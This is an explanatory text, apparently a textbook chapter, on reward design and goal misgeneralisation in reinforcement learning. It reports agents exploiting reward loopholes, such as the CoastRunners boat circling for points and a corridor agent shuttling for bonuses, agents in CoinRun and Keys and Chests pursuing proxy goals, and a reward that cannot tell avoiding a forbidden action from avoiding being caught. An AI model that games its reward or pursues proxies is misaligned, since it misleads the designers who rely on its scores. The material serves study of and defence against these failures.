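An outer loop selects rewards by a measured score, which depends partly on luck. Suppose 20 candidate rewards all produce agents that win exactly half their games in the long run, and the program tests each agent in 100 games. The best of the 20 will win about 59 on average. The search then keeps a reward that is no better than the others and overestimates its agent's win rate by about nine percentage points. Testing that agent in new games would reveal the error. Training new agents with the same reward is a better test, because it also shows whether the first agent's results came from the reward or from a lucky training run.

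More games don't help if the measure is wrong, as Wang and colleagues found when they applied their warnings to simulated running robots. Those tasks have no definition of success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero alongside rewards of about 2,000. This combination triggered the flooding warning after every trial, and the language model removed parts of the reward that had been working. In the one-legged Hopper task, the resulting agents had an average return of 525, while agents trained with the original reward for the same total number of episodes reached 882. Turning off the false warning didn't eliminate the difference.

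A search can also fit its test conditions too closely. The FTW agents evolved their rewards by playing against each other on random maps. Jaderberg and colleagues later let two professional game testers practise against them on a single complex map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours, the testers could win consistently by learning the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. On new random maps, the testers won only 25% of games even after 12 hours of practice, so the weakness was limited, but the agents' games against each other had not removed it.

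A reward that does best in short trials may also fail with a stronger algorithm or a much longer run, as the corridor bonus of 0.3 would, so the designer has to retest it under those conditions. Even then, the outer loop can select a bad reward if its objective is flawed. If the designers of the CoastRunners agent had searched for the reward that produced the highest game score, the search would have favoured rewards that taught the boat to circle in the lagoon.

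## What the trained agent goes on pursuing, and how to test it

Even when the best policy under a reward is the one the designer wants, training can produce an agent that does something else. Training usually stops before the agent reaches the best policy. The agent also learns only from the games it has played, and early rewards affect how it plays later ones. If a bonus draws it to one side of a map, for example, it learns little about the other side. Two policies can also score the same throughout training but behave differently in a new situation.

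In the corridor, the prize is always in cell 4, so an agent that always moves right makes the same moves as one that looks for the prize and walks to it. No reward can distinguish these two policies, with or without shaping, because identical moves earn identical rewards. The agents behave differently only when the prize is somewhere else.

Suppose the corridor has nine cells, and the agent starts in the middle and can see the prize at one end. The table gives each policy's returns and its average return when the prize is on the left in 2% or 20% of training games.

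| Policy | Prize on the right | Prize on the left | Average, 2% on the left | Average, 20% on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the prize | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Always move right | 0.729 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.583 |

If the prize is on the left in 2% of training games, always moving right lowers the average reward by only about 0.015 per game, so training may stop before the agent learns to look for the prize. An agent that always moves right will never win if every later game has the prize on the left.

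Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. They also assume that the true goal and some proxy goal, such as reaching the right-hand end, call for different behaviour in only a small share α of the training levels. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within that margin pursues the proxy in every level. The theorem shows that training could produce such a policy, but not how likely this is.

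### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent learned from screen images using PPO. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the episode, and 0 for everything else.

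In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place. The agent usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its reward specified.

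The CoinRun reward was correct, because it contained no intermediate rewards and an agent could earn it only by doing what the designers wanted. Unlike the CoastRunners boat, which got a high score for the wrong behaviour, the CoinRun agent got a low score on the same reward that had trained it. Checking the reward function for mistakes would not have revealed the problem.

Varying the coin's position in training largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. So an agent can learn to pursue the coin even when few training levels distinguish it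 from the end of the level, though the theorem allows it to fail in that case.

A success rate alone can hide the failure, because an agent running to the right will often hit a coin by accident. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. It didn't seek out the coin, and it kept running to the right after it passed the coin.

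Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. An agent that learned to find cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In these mazes, placing the cheese at random within a small region near the corner during training didn't help much, because the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. So the variation a designer needs seems to depend on the game and on how the positions vary.

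The Keys and Chests game comes closest to the case of an intermediate reward. The agent needs a key to open each chest and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it also tried to reach the pictures of keys that the game displays in a corner of the screen.

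This agent received no reward for collecting keys, so leaving out intermediate rewards isn't enough to prevent such a habit. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn proxies that are simpler than the true goal or give more frequent feedback. If so, a bonus for each key would probably have strengthened the habit, but they didn't test this.

To prevent such failures, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own. In the nine-cell corridor, always moving right has a regret of 0 when the prize is on the right and 0.729 when it is on the left. A program that selected high-regret levels would keep putting the prize on the left until the agent learned to go there. In their grid-world experiments, agents trained with existing regret-based methods misgeneralised less than agents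 trained on randomly sampled levels, though they still failed in some cases. The approach also needs a reward that is correct in unusual levels, which the designer may never have examined.

### Does an agent pursue its reward?

Researchers disagree about how to describe what reward does to an agent. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents generally don't learn to pursue reward itself. In his view, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so the agent may end up pursuing something those computations were about, such as the coin or the right-hand side of the screen.

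His example is an AI that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Each reward strengthens whatever helps the AI recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. The AI might later work out that it could press the button itself. But it has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so training hasn't strengthened any tendency to do so, and it has no particular reason to press the button.

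Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a level, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it.

This seems to conflict with the theorems guaranteeing that some learners find the best policy. Those theorems require the learner to keep trying every action in every state, which is easy in the corridor. In a large game the agent never sees most states, and Turner points out that an AI in the real world that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He later limited the essay's claims to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. He also accepts that reward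 could become one of an agent's weaker goals.

Other alignment researchers accepted much of this account, but some replied that it was not new because earlier work had already separated an agent's learned goal from its reward. Others thought Turner went too far in advising people to stop looking for rewards that would be safe to maximise. Designers have few better ways to influence what an agent learns, so improving the reward is worthwhile even if the agent never adopts it as a goal.

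Later discussion distinguished more carefully between the reward and the agent's learned estimate of value. An agent that plans ahead often uses the estimate to choose between plans, and the reward can correct a mistake only after the agent has acted. Similarly, people avoid an addictive drug they have never tried because they judge taking it to be a bad plan, even though the drug would be rewarding. A reward based only on observed behaviour is also the same whether the agent avoids a forbidden action or just avoids getting caught.

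The two views make different predictions about the five-cell corridor with a bonus of 0.3 for every right move. If the agent pursues reward and understands the game, it should shuttle between cells 2 and 3 even if it has never tried shuttling, and go for the prize as soon as it knows the bonus has ended. On Turner's account, an agent that has only walked to the prize should keep doing so while the bonus lasts, and one that has learned to shuttle may keep shuttling after the bonus ends. A potential-based reward could also leave a lasting habit, because it affects which moves the agent learns first.

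CoinRun fits Turner's account but doesn't settle whether it is right. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so an agent that pursued reward and wrongly expected to find it there would also have run past the coin. Telling the two explanations apart would require an agent that knew where the reward was and still chose something else. Both explanations give designers a reason to test the trained agent as well as the reward function.

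### Checking the reward

The easiest test is Knox's plot of the true return beside the shaped return. For the corridor agent, it would show the true return collapsing when the agent discovers shuttling. Knox adds that keeping the two rewards separate also lets them have different discount factors, so the designer can discount the reward used for learning without changing the measure of success. The plot can't show a problem that hasn't yet affected the training games. The CoinRun agent would have looked excellent on it, because running right also led to the coin in training.

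Designers can also search for loops that increase the return. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests taking a recorded run that contains unwanted behaviour, removing that behaviour with as few changes as possible, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. The corridor's break-even bonus of about 0.268 came from a similar comparison between stepping back from cell 3 and finishing directly.

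This test finds only loops that an agent has discovered or a person has imagined. In their review of 19 papers on self-driving cars, Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because the designers had adjusted their rewards until the obvious loopholes disappeared. They did find a subtler case in a racing game, where a reward for staying in the centre of the track kept the agent from taking the best line.

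A broader test compares the ranking of whole games by total reward with a person's ranking. Knox calls this the most powerful method he knows for finding a misaligned reward. Of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could check, seven gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. This can easily happen when an agent is rewarded for progress. If the reward is 1 for each step forward and −1 for a crash, a car that takes four steps and then crashes gets a return of 3, while a parked car gets 0.

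The same check works for the chess reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0.1 per capture. If a draw is worth 0, losing after taking 11 pieces returns 0.1, which is more than a draw with no captures, though few players would prefer the loss.

Knox and colleagues extend the test to gambles. They take a safe outcome B, a worse outcome A and a better outcome C, and find the probability p at which

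G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

where G is the undiscounted return. At this probability, the reward treats the gamble as equal to the safe outcome, and the designer can ask whether people would too. Suppose the chess agent can win now for a return of 1, or first take ten more pieces at the risk of losing. Winning after the captures returns 2 and losing after them returns 0, so p is 0.5. The reward therefore treats a certain win as no better than an even chance of losing.

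For the driving rewards, they converted p into the distance between crashes at which driving is as good as staying parked. None of the nine required the car to drive more safely than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine was for the racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

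One defence of such lenient rewards is that a heavy penalty for crashing may teach an inexperienced agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the realistic penalty in the true reward and using a temporary shaping reward to offset part of it early in training. As with other schedules that fade out a reward, the agent may keep a habit after the reward for it is gone.

Comparing rankings relies on people's judgments and can miss bad cases that nobody thought to compare. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward's ranking matches a person's, but warns that the measure may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. Even a perfect match wouldn't show what a network has learned. The CoinRun reward would pass this test, since any designer would rank getting the coin above missing it.

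### Checking what the agent has learned

The designer can test whether an intermediate reward is holding an agent back by removing it and continuing training. It helps to train a second copy for the same amount of time with the reward still in place, because the agent might improve from more practice alone. If only the copy without the reward gets better at the true objective, the reward was probably the obstacle. If neither improves, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may already be playing as well as it can, or it may have stopped trying the moves it would need to find a better strategy.

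Experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) suggest that earlier goals can also persist through successful retraining. Brown and Young used PPO to train 96 agents in two stages of 3 million steps each. In each stage, the agents learned to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and for most of them the object changed in the second stage. Afterwards, agents still tended to pursue objects that shared a colour or shape with the first goal, even if the second goal shared neither with it.

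If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent valued that feature more strongly than if it had appeared only in the second goal. It also learned to value the second goal's new feature less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

These results are only a partial guide to what happens when a designer removes a bonus. In the runs that Brown and Young analysed for persistence, the maze contained only the current goal object, so agents in the second stage had little chance to learn that the first object no longer earned a reward. In most games, the agent can still capture pieces or collect gold after the bonus for doing so has ended. Further training can teach it that the detour no longer earns extra reward, provided it still explores. The agent is more likely to keep pursuing a feature that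 is missing from later training and reappears when people use the agent.

The most direct way to test what an agent pursues is to move the rewarded feature away from the goal, as in CoinRun. If a designer has rewarded an agent for picking up a key on the way to a locked door, they can leave the door open and put the key in a dead end. An agent that still fetches the key has learned to pursue it for more than opening the door. Brown and Young ran a more systematic test by placing two objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

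They also checked whether each agent's choices were consistent. They used some of the pairs to give every object a score, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. About 90% of these predictions were correct. An agent's preferences can therefore be fairly consistent even in situations that training never covered, so a designer may be able to learn a lot about them from a sample of pairs.

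In this test, the designer should count runs in which the agent dies or gets stuck separately, because those show a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal, and should also measure how often an agent would reach the feature by accident. Langosco and colleagues did this by working out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it.

A test can distinguish only the features that the designer varies separately. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to go to the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to move right. Yet its value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. A designer who looked only at the value estimate would have wrongly predicted where the agent would go.

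It can also be hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. The networks and images differed, so a designer shouldn't assume a result from one game will hold in another.

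### How experts design rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students and advanced undergraduates, designed a reward. They had an hour to train an agent for the Hungry–Thirsty game, where the score is the number of steps the agent spends not hungry, and the agent can't eat while thirsty. They chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst (each present or absent). Each participant received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents.

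The available algorithms could learn from the game's score, but 97% of participants added intermediate rewards. The researchers then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as well in the game as the best possible policy. 83% of the rewards passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners.

A common mistake was to rank the four situations by how good they seemed and give each a matching reward, without considering how rewards add up over time. In the interviews, 83% of participants described doing this. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 on every step. Only 30% of participants mentioned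 that accumulated reward is important.

Participants tried about four reward functions on average. Booth and colleagues also tested all of each participant's rewards with three standard algorithms, to see whether people had fitted their reward to the particular algorithm and settings they were using. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layout, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one algorithm.

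This figure may overstate the problem. The threshold for "clearly better" was 20,000 points over 5,000 games, or four extra steps without hunger per 200-step game. Because the comparisons covered several rewards and three algorithms, some differences of that size could be due to chance. Other differences were much larger. With one algorithm, the reward a participant discarded led to about 28 steps without hunger per game, while the one they submitted led to 0.2.

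Computer experiments in the same paper show more directly that a good reward for one learner may be poor for another. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning and ranked them by the true score the agents collected during training. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Changing the learning rate had a similar effect, with a correlation of 0.11 between the rankings.

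In a smaller comparison of different algorithms, agents trained with one reward had an average total score of 232,055 with DDQN, a form of Q-learning that uses neural networks, and 107 with A2C, a policy-gradient method. Because the researchers had chosen this reward for its large difference, they ran it 30 more times with each algorithm. The averages were then about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was smaller, but a designer who switched from DDQN to A2C without retesting the reward could still have lost most of the agent's performance.
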